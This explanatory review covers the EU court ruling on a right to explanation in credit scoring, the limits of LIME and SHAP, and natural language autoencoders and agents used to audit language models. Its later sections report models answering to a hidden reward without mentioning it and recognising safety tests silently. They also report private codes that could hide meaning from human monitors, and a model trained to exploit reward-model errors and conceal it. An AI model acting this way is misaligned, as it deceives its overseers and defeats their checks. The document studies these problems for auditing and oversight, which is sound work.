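On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A scoring company must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data, even if its calculations are complex. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the company used them.

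The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept, for example, an explanation of how far different data would have changed the customer's result. A company might tell a customer, "We would have rated you creditworthy if you had had no unpaid bills in the past year." In CK's case, the company also had to explain any difference between the assessment it had shown her and the one it had used.

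A company that claims a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' rights and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not permit such a blanket exclusion.

Under this arrangement, the customer receives an explanation she can understand, but someone else may have to check whether it is faithful to the scoring model as well as plausible. CK could not have checked this with what the company gave her, but an authority with the secret formula could if it had the staff and skill to test the model.

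### LIME and SHAP

A company can find the reasons for a credit score directly in the formula that produced it if the formula is short. When the score comes from a large model, the company may need an explainer, a separate system that feeds inputs to the model and analyzes its outputs. LIME and SHAP are two widely used explainers.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one, around a single decision:

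1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record.
2. Run each copy through the scoring model.
3. Give each copy a weight, with more weight for copies closer to the original.
4. Fit a formula with only a few terms to the results, making the weighted sum of its squared errors as small as possible.

The formula's terms serve as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that was 94% accurate at telling messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and found that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". They also warned that if a model is highly irregular even close to the case being explained, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully.

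SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, divides the difference between an applicant's score and a base score among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. In the version easiest to follow, the explainer starts with a reference applicant and switches the inputs, one at a time, to the real applicant's values. It records how much each switch changes the score, repeats this for every possible order of switching, and takes the average. For input *i* out of *n*, the result is

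φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [f(S and *i*) − f(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other inputs and f(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their real values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The inputs' contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must have a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input adds more to the prediction.

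### How a contribution of zero can mislead

Suppose that a model uses only income and address, and that the reference applicant scores 500. With the real applicant's income alone the score is 540, with her address alone it is 480, and with both it is 560. If income comes first, it adds 40 and address then adds 20. If address comes first, it subtracts 20 and income then adds 80. SHAP averages the two orders:

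- income: (40 + 80)/2 = 60
- address: (20 − 20)/2 = 0

The contributions add up to 60, the difference between 560 and 500. But an applicant who reads "address: 0" will probably conclude that her address made no difference, even though it changed the score by 20 points in both comparisons. If the lender requires 550, she gets the loan with her own address and would not get it with the reference applicant's.

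A second model can produce the same explanation while ignoring address altogether.

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 500 |
| Income only | 540 | 560 |
| Address only | 480 | 500 |
| Both | 560 | 560 |
| SHAP contribution of income | 60 | 60 |
| SHAP contribution of address | 0 | 0 |

The SHAP values don't distinguish the two models, but the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested does. Changing only the applicant's address to the reference value lowers her score by 20 points in the first model and doesn't change it in the second.

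LIME can give a third answer. Suppose it uses the same four cases and halves a case's weight for each input that differs from the applicant's. For the first model, its best-fitting formula attributes about 67 points to income and about 7 to address. If the weights fall more steeply, these figures move towards 80 and 20. LIME and SHAP therefore give different answers for a model with just two inputs, even though neither calculation contains an arithmetical error.

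### How reliable the explainers are

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers, and 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The methods tended to disagree more there than on criminal-justice data with fewer inputs.

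Even a single explainer can give different reasons for the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same loan refusal. The first run gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three reasons. The second gave savings, the applicant's current account and credit history. This can happen because SHAP usually has to estimate its averages. For a model with 16 inputs, there are 65,536 ways to choose which inputs keep the applicant's values, and the explainer typically fills in the rest from a random sample of other people's records.

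A lender could reduce this problem with more computing. In one of Hwang and colleagues' tests, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds a case. At that speed, a bank could explain each refusal several times and at least see whether the reasons changed. But agreement between runs does not make an explanation faithful, because one way of choosing the sample gave steadier results that could still differ sharply from those based on all the training records.

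Even an exact calculation has limits. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered explainers whose contributions add up to the difference from the base score and which treat each input separately when inputs do not interact. SHAP is one of them. They asked whether a user could tell from such an explanation what a change in one input would do, for example whether it would raise or lower the score. For sufficiently flexible models, they proved that any rule for deciding between two possible behaviours satisfies

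sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of a correct answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and specificity is the guaranteed chance when the second is. A coin toss gets 0.5 for each, so it already reaches the limit. The proof constructs pairs of models that, like the two in the table, have identical explanations but behave differently near the applicant.

This is a worst-case result and does not apply to simple linear models. But in experiments with trained neural networks, SHAP performed close to guessing on most tasks, including some with credit-approval data. LIME sometimes did much better. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detected more than 90% of important effects with no false alarms. The owner of a scoring model can easily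 run such tests, but a customer cannot.

More recent tests have had mixed results. Some of the better ones are in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), where LIME and SHAP each failed a test of faithfulness in 6% of cases on housing data. On wine data, LIME failed in 20% of cases and SHAP in 26%, still far better than random explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's simple formula typically accounted for only about 54% of the variation in the model's output near the case it was explaining, and SHAP's explanations changed more than LIME's when the testers grouped numbers into ranges. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) used a different measure of stability and found SHAP steadier than LIME. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both highly unstable on bank and home-equity loan data.

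The best advice for lenders may come from *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which compared explanations across models of credit-card default in Taiwan. The rankings of the strongest and weakest inputs were stable, but those of the others varied considerably. A bank could fairly confidently name the strongest factor in its data but should be careful about naming the fourth. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that a company can also deliberately mislead both explainers.

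### Choosing which reasons to give

Tests of explainers conflict partly because "faithful" can mean several things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the factors an explanation names and checks whether the model gives the same result. Another removes those factors and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a model penalises applicants who have either a short credit history or high debts, and one applicant has both. An explanation that names only her debts passes the first test, because her debts alone bring the penalty, but fails the second, because her short history still brings it when the debts are removed.

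The choice matters in the United States, where lenders must give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a form of SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to a risk score, though neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

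Explanations that describe one change at a time can also omit relevant factors. For the applicant with a short history and high debts, no single change removes the penalty, so such an explanation might mention neither factor. The Court of Justice's suggestion does not limit companies to single changes, and a good explanation would sometimes need to combine two.

### Models that need no explainer

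Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid these problems by not using such models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that an explainer cannot be completely faithful, because if it reproduced the model exactly, nobody would need the original model. Rudin also argued that when data comes in meaningful columns, such as income and payment history, a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate as a complex one. A familiar example of a simple model is a scorecard that adds points for each factor. Because its factors do not interact, SHAP's contributions match the effects of changing each factor directly, as they do for the second model in the table.

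One reply is that lenders would lose accuracy. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reviews a decade of comparisons in credit scoring and describes the advantage of combined decision trees over logistic regression, a standard simple method, as "material but not overwhelming". Even a small advantage can be worth a lot to a bank with millions of loans. But Rudin's approach can offer better models than logistic regression, so lenders would probably lose less accuracy than the comparison suggests.

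Simple models can also be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a linear formula with hundreds of important terms. They also note that an explainer that works on any model lets a developer compare several models before choosing one. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. This finding is a good reason to test simple models on real users, but it doesn't make explanations of complex models more faithful.

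Rudin's case is strong for credit, where the data mostly come in meaningful columns and a refusal matters to the applicant. But a simple model alone would not have helped OQ or CK, because a company can keep a one-page scorecard secret as easily as a neural network. Both scoring companies relied on trade secrecy, and neither judgment suggests that they could not understand their own scores.

### The law at the end of 2026

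In the US, the duty to give principal reasons remains in force. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that this did not change the underlying law. The official interpretation still requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on certain "high-risk" AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated. The affected person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies where other EU law does not already provide the same one.

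This could bring back the problem in OQ's case. A bank that buys scores may argue that it is not the deployer because it does not use the scoring system itself. Even if it does count as the deployer, it may not know the reasons for a score. The Act tries to deal with this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to give deployers enough information to interpret the results. However, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027.

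Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is less clear whether customers must also wait for the right to an explanation. For now, a refused applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR, because the 2023 ruling lets her take it directly to the scoring company.

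## Two models trained to put a third model's internal states into words

LIME and SHAP treat a model as a closed box, but researchers can also have a language model describe what is inside. In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and briefly described what they had in common. The team then scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. Few labels scored well, which is why the project's figure for interpretable neurons, mentioned earlier, was only 1.7%. Even a label with a high score could mislead. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, relay the OpenAI team's warning that a label may describe something that merely accompanies what the neuron responds to, and so may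 fail on different text.

A neuron's label describes one small part of a model. In May 2026 Anthropic published a way to translate an entire activation, which can contain thousands of numbers, into English. The method, called a natural language autoencoder, uses two language models. One turns a third model's activation into English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must contain a good deal of information about it. The text may still be false, and most research since May has been about how often this happens and how much it matters.

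### From an activation to text and back

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hold a separate activation for each token at each layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, begin with a target model, whose activations they want to understand, and make two more copies of it. One copy becomes the verbalizer, which writes the text, and the other becomes the reconstructor. A single round trip has three steps:

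1. The target model reads a passage, and the researchers copy out its activation *h* for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed instruction to describe an activation, with *h* inserted where a token would normally go. It writes an explanation *z*, made up of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads *z* but never sees *h*. It has only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, and a simple learned adjustment turns its own last activation into an estimate of *h*, written AR(*z*).

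The researchers train both copies to reduce the loss

L = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²,

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. They first scale every activation to the same length, so only its direction counts. They report their results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gave 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

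An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore give both copies a warm start. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read many passages and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" where each passage broke off. Opus 4.5 never saw the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the passages. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

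The next stage improves both copies together. Ordinary training works for the reconstructor because a small change in its weights makes a small, calculable change in the error. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because words do not change by small amounts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several outputs and training favours those with the highest reward. Here the reward is essentially the negative of the reconstruction error, −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖². If the verbalizer writes three explanations of one activation that lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes explanations like the first more likely and those like the third less likely. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style it learned during the warm start.

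The finished autoencoders reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the total number of steps by about the same factor. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

### The rabbit, the mouse and other checks

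The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line about "a starving rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation at the line break:

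*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text).

The number α sets the strength of the change. When it was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The change worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were garbled, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

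The experiment is fairly good evidence that the explanation reflected something the model uses. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because adding "mouse" to an activation might make the word more likely whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a note showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour on the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the model's choice, but point out that it might represent the instructions rather than a belief about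 them.

The best-supported case concerns a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from replying in Russian. The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. The explanations had led the researchers to examples they could read for themselves, but only retraining the model without those examples could prove that they caused the fault.

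In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone, though a less careful reader could easily have concluded that it had.

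Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers looked for signs that Claude recognised safety tests without saying so. They found them in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Because nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, the researchers checked their measure by varying the conditions. More realistic prompts tended to lower it, and artificially strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested raised it.

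Šekrst and Geld object that the measure would change in the same way if the activations encoded only that a prompt looked artificial or had the format of a benchmark. This objection seems right, because the experiments show that the explanations track some difference between tests and real use, but not that the difference is a belief. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, it detected less than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

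### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Its developers train it on activations for which they already know the answers, for instance because a hidden instruction told the target model what to discuss. Each question contains a placeholder token. After its second layer, the oracle scales the target model's activation to match the size of its own at that token, adds the two, and then answers as usual.

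An oracle is convenient when an investigator knows what to ask. But the question can hint at an answer, and the oracle may then give a plausible one without finding anything in the activation. A verbalizer isn't asked a question, so it gets no such hint. It is also hard to think of a question that would have led an investigator from a reply in Russian to badly translated training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles to see whether the training carried over. The training helped, but simpler preparation often worked about as well. Rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by 10%. When the researchers asked one oracle to explain a model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up, unrelated story about memorable brand names.

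### How often the explanations are wrong

A confabulation is a false detail that an explaining model presents as an observation. The explanation of the carrot couplet, for example, quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the prompt. Another explanation named a specific Korean chronicle that the passage, which was about Korean historical records, did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split explanations from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder into separate claims and check each against the passage. Haiku 4.5 made some mistakes, but general claims were clearly supported more often than specific ones. About 64% of claims about general themes were supported, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or work and 24% of claims about finer details. Most false claims were at least related to the passage. Further training didn't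 reduce the rate of false claims.

The researchers follow four working rules:

- Read explanations for their themes, and distrust individual details.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims are more often true.
- Check any claim about the passage against the passage itself.
- Confirm important findings by an independent method.

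They tested the first two rules only on claims about the passage, because only those have answers anyone can look up. Claims that the model is hiding something may be more or less reliable than claims about a Korean chronicle. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to confirm findings independently works best where it is least needed. Engineers could check the replies in Russian against training data, but if a production model has a hidden goal, they may have no independent record of it. A regulator who believes the explanations show the model's real thoughts might then treat the absence of a hidden goal from the explanations as proof that the model has none.

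### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false explanation

The loss compares two lists of numbers and does not measure whether the text between them is true. The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* gives an example in which Mike is alive in the passage but the verbalizer writes that James is. The false name is still useful to the reconstructor because it is a man's name, and the activation for "James" is probably close to the one for "Mike". In the post's tests on one model, about 90% of specific claims had no support in the passage. But replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation lowered the FVE by 0.219, while changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072, so many of the false details were useful to the reconstructor.

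Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found what looks like the reverse. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in explanations from an autoencoder Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of specific claims. It survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto removed the content words. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test often misses claims that do matter. The two results may also be compatible, since if an explanation mentions a rabbit six times, changing one mention affects the reconstruction little, but changing all six affects it a lot. A good reconstruction did not show that an individual claim was true in either test.

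Šekrst and Geld make a more basic objection, that a description can identify something without explaining it. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, the second could be wrong or missing without affecting the score. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from a question about Dallas to the answer "Austin".

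Their alternative is to intervene on the model's internal states. In earlier work at Anthropic, researchers replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This kind of test can prove an explanation wrong, but it takes far more work per prompt. The rabbit and mouse experiment was also an intervention, so the objection applies less to Anthropic's best cases than to the many more explanations that people will read without testing.

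### Private languages

Two models that train only with each other could develop a code that nobody else understands. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studies this risk with ideas from emergent communication, the field that examines how artificial agents come to share a language. Take any verbalizer AV and reconstructor AR, and a rule σ that exchanges texts one for one. Suppose the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor reverses σ before reading. Then

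(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

where ∘ means that the operation on the right happens first. The two exchanges cancel out, so every reconstruction is exactly the same as before.

If σ swaps "rabbit" and "mouse", for example, the verbalizer writes "mouse" when the activation encodes a rabbit, and the reconstructor decodes it as "rabbit". The FVE does not change, but a human reader would think the activation encodes a mouse. Denamganaï concludes that no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that a person will understand the explanations correctly.

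The proof shows only what could happen, and in practice the warm start and the penalty on changes of style both push the verbalizer towards ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They saw garbled text in some early runs without a warm start, and they think enough further training could produce a code.

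Dingeto found private codes in all five standard runs of a small artificial experiment where the true content of every activation was known. In these runs, the reconstructor relied on the verbalizer's false wording. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Denamganaï tried a similar substitution on two released autoencoders and found signs of a private code in the one for Google's Gemma-3-12B but not the one for Qwen2.5-7B. Private codes are therefore a real risk, but probably not the main reason the released autoencoders make false claims.

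The warm start also greatly affects how plausible the summaries are. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder on deliberately implausible summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normal one, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The experiment used a small model, and even the normal version did far worse than Anthropic's. In the same study, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary. Training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies carries no information about the activation. Training can evidently remove useless text, but it does little to remove false text that helps the reconstructor.

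### Rewarding true claims

One remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the passage. The share of the verbalizer's names and numbers that appeared there rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE barely changed. But the check looks only for exact matches, so a verbalizer could score well by copying names without getting anything else right.

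Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model's judgments of whole explanations as a training reward. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes mostly by becoming vague. Given a passage about a Korean language programme that handed out Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbalizer invented links to Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely" at a university. Applying the reward only in a short final stage worked better, raising accuracy substantially with little added vagueness.

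Dingeto would change the target model instead. The method adds small predictors during the target model's training to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. New verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time in the artificial experiment, but only 44 to 46% of the time for a small pretrained language model. Developers would also have to choose the facts in advance, so they could miss problems nobody had thought of.

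### Whether the explanations help an investigator

An explanation with many false details could still be useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Mossing also co-wrote Anthropic's original paper, so the study is partly a test of the method by one of its developers.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to estimate when a text was written or how old a blogger was, or identify an essayist's native language. It was usually more accurate when given explanations of its own activations than when given the text itself. The explanations brought out information that the model held but could not report. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an investigator with access to both models would often learn more by giving the text to the stronger one.

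Every score improved greatly in the first 100 training steps. After that, the results diverged, although the reconstructions kept getting better.

| What the explanation should reveal | Effect of training from step 100 to step 500 |
|---|---|
| A secret word the model has learned to hide | Mostly continues to improve |
| A concept the researchers have inserted into the activations | Mostly continues to improve |
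| The period in which a book was written | Declines |
| The technique behind an answer to a maths problem | Declines |
| A blogger's age | Little change |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information an auditor wants may help little in rebuilding the activation, so longer training replaces it with information that helps more. Developers who choose a version of the verbalizer by its FVE alone may therefore choose one that is worse for auditing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that explanations became more informative during training, though they used different tests and some of the gains were small. Bazzani and Mossing got better results on most tests when they gave the verbalizer activations from several layers and from earlier tokens.

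The test with the misleading hint matters most for explaining behaviour, because it concerns what caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï ran a similar test on two other models and reached a different conclusion. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to detect one property, could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. At least in those models, the activations contained the information and the verbalizer left it out.

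Denamganaï also tested whether a reader could use the explanations to tell true statements from false ones. Each true statement about a conversation appeared beside up to eight false versions that changed one or two of its claims. On the test's scale, 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect score. A language model that read the explanations scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When it read the conversation itself, it scored 92 to 100%. An activation oracle's answers gave 19%, although Denamganaï asked it only for a general description, which is not how its developers trained it to work. Readers of the explanations were much better at recognising which conversation a statement came from. These results fit Anthropic's advice to trust the explanations' themes over their details, but they also show that the explanations offer little to someone who needs the details.

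The most favourable later results come from Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They combined activations arithmetically, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to the released verbalizers for four models. When they took the activations at the words themselves, the explanations named the expected word, such as "queen", 80 to 87% of the time, and almost never named the subtracted word. The verbalizers had never trained on such combinations, so they could hardly have memorised the answers. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained to hide a secret word, and the explanations of the difference usually revealed the word.

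These results are good evidence that verbalizers respond to what an activation contains. But naming a concept is easier than explaining what the model does with it, and the same study found that other methods were still better at detecting a model that had learned harmful behaviour. Investigators may not need every explanation to be right if they use explanations mainly as leads, as AI agents that audit other models have done.

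### What one activation leaves out

A verbalizer reads one activation, for one token at one layer, so it can miss information even within a single model. Bazzani and Mossing found that six of their secret words were easier to recover from an earlier layer than from the one the verbalizer was trained on. Denamganaï explains that a single activation also doesn't determine what the model does next, because later layers draw on the activations for earlier tokens too. Even a perfect explanation of that activation would leave out part of the cause of the model's behavior.

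Reading every explanation is not practical. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at around that transcript length. For a team of 20 agents with transcripts of the same size, the explanations would total 100 million tokens, and reading them would require another system.

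When models are connected, explaining more of one model's activations may not reveal an error it received from another. Suppose one agent misreads a delivery date as Tuesday and passes it to a second, which books a lorry for the wrong day. An explanation of the second agent's activation might correctly mention a delivery on Tuesday, but it would probably not reveal the mistake, because the wrong date arrived in the same form as a correct one would have. An investigator needs a trace of the messages to see where the date came from and which of the first agent's activations to examine.

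Feedback makes this harder. Even a perfect account of one Amazon bookseller's pricing program would have left out the other bookseller's rule. None of the tests of natural language autoencoders described here involves models that respond to one another, so it is unknown how well the explanations would work when several models jointly cause an event.

Access would also limit what an investigator could read. Each autoencoder is trained for one layer of one model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that it usually still works on lightly modified versions of that model, but a network of different models would need a separate autoencoder for each. Training one requires the model's weights, and using it requires the activations. A company that connects its agent to another company's would normally have neither for the other agent, and would have to rely on the messages the two agents exchanged.

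## AI agents that investigate another model

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text, but someone still has to decide which activation to read, what to infer about the model from the text and how to check that inference. Researchers now often give that work to an AI agent. The agent forms a hypothesis about the model, designs a test, runs it and revises the hypothesis if the result doesn't fit.

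### Testing and revising a label

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one such system, InterpAgent. It works mainly on features, which are patterns that a sparse autoencoder has learned to find in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one concept.

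A user might ask for features related to Spanish. One part of InterpAgent runs Spanish and other prompts through the model and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active on the Spanish ones. A second part explains a chosen feature in a loop:

1. Propose a label, based on the passages that activate the feature most.
2. Write 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar prompts that should not.
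3. Run all 24 through the model and record how active the feature is on each.
4. Rank the competing labels on seven measures and average the ranks. One measure is how well a language model can use the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature.
5. Write new labels that address the weakest results, and return to step 2.

The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the best label stops changing. One feature's original label was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the revised labels all mentioned informal French, which was the feature's main trigger. For another feature, the loop never settled on one label. "Coding snippets and equations" did about as well as a label about medical research, so the system flagged the feature as having more than one meaning.

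A revised label ranked first for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the loop and for 83% when Claude 4 Sonnet did, though the second figure covers only 60 features. Each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, a revised label would still rank first 80% of the time. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first 37% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance. The loop clearly helps with some features, but these rates don't show that a typical revision improves the label.

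### An agent against a misaligned model

Finding out why a model misbehaves is harder than labelling a feature, because the agent is not told where to look. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden aim, then challenge investigators to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in an earlier game. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the same kind of model.

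The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had deliberately misaligned in two stages. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. The study listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The developers then trained the target to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

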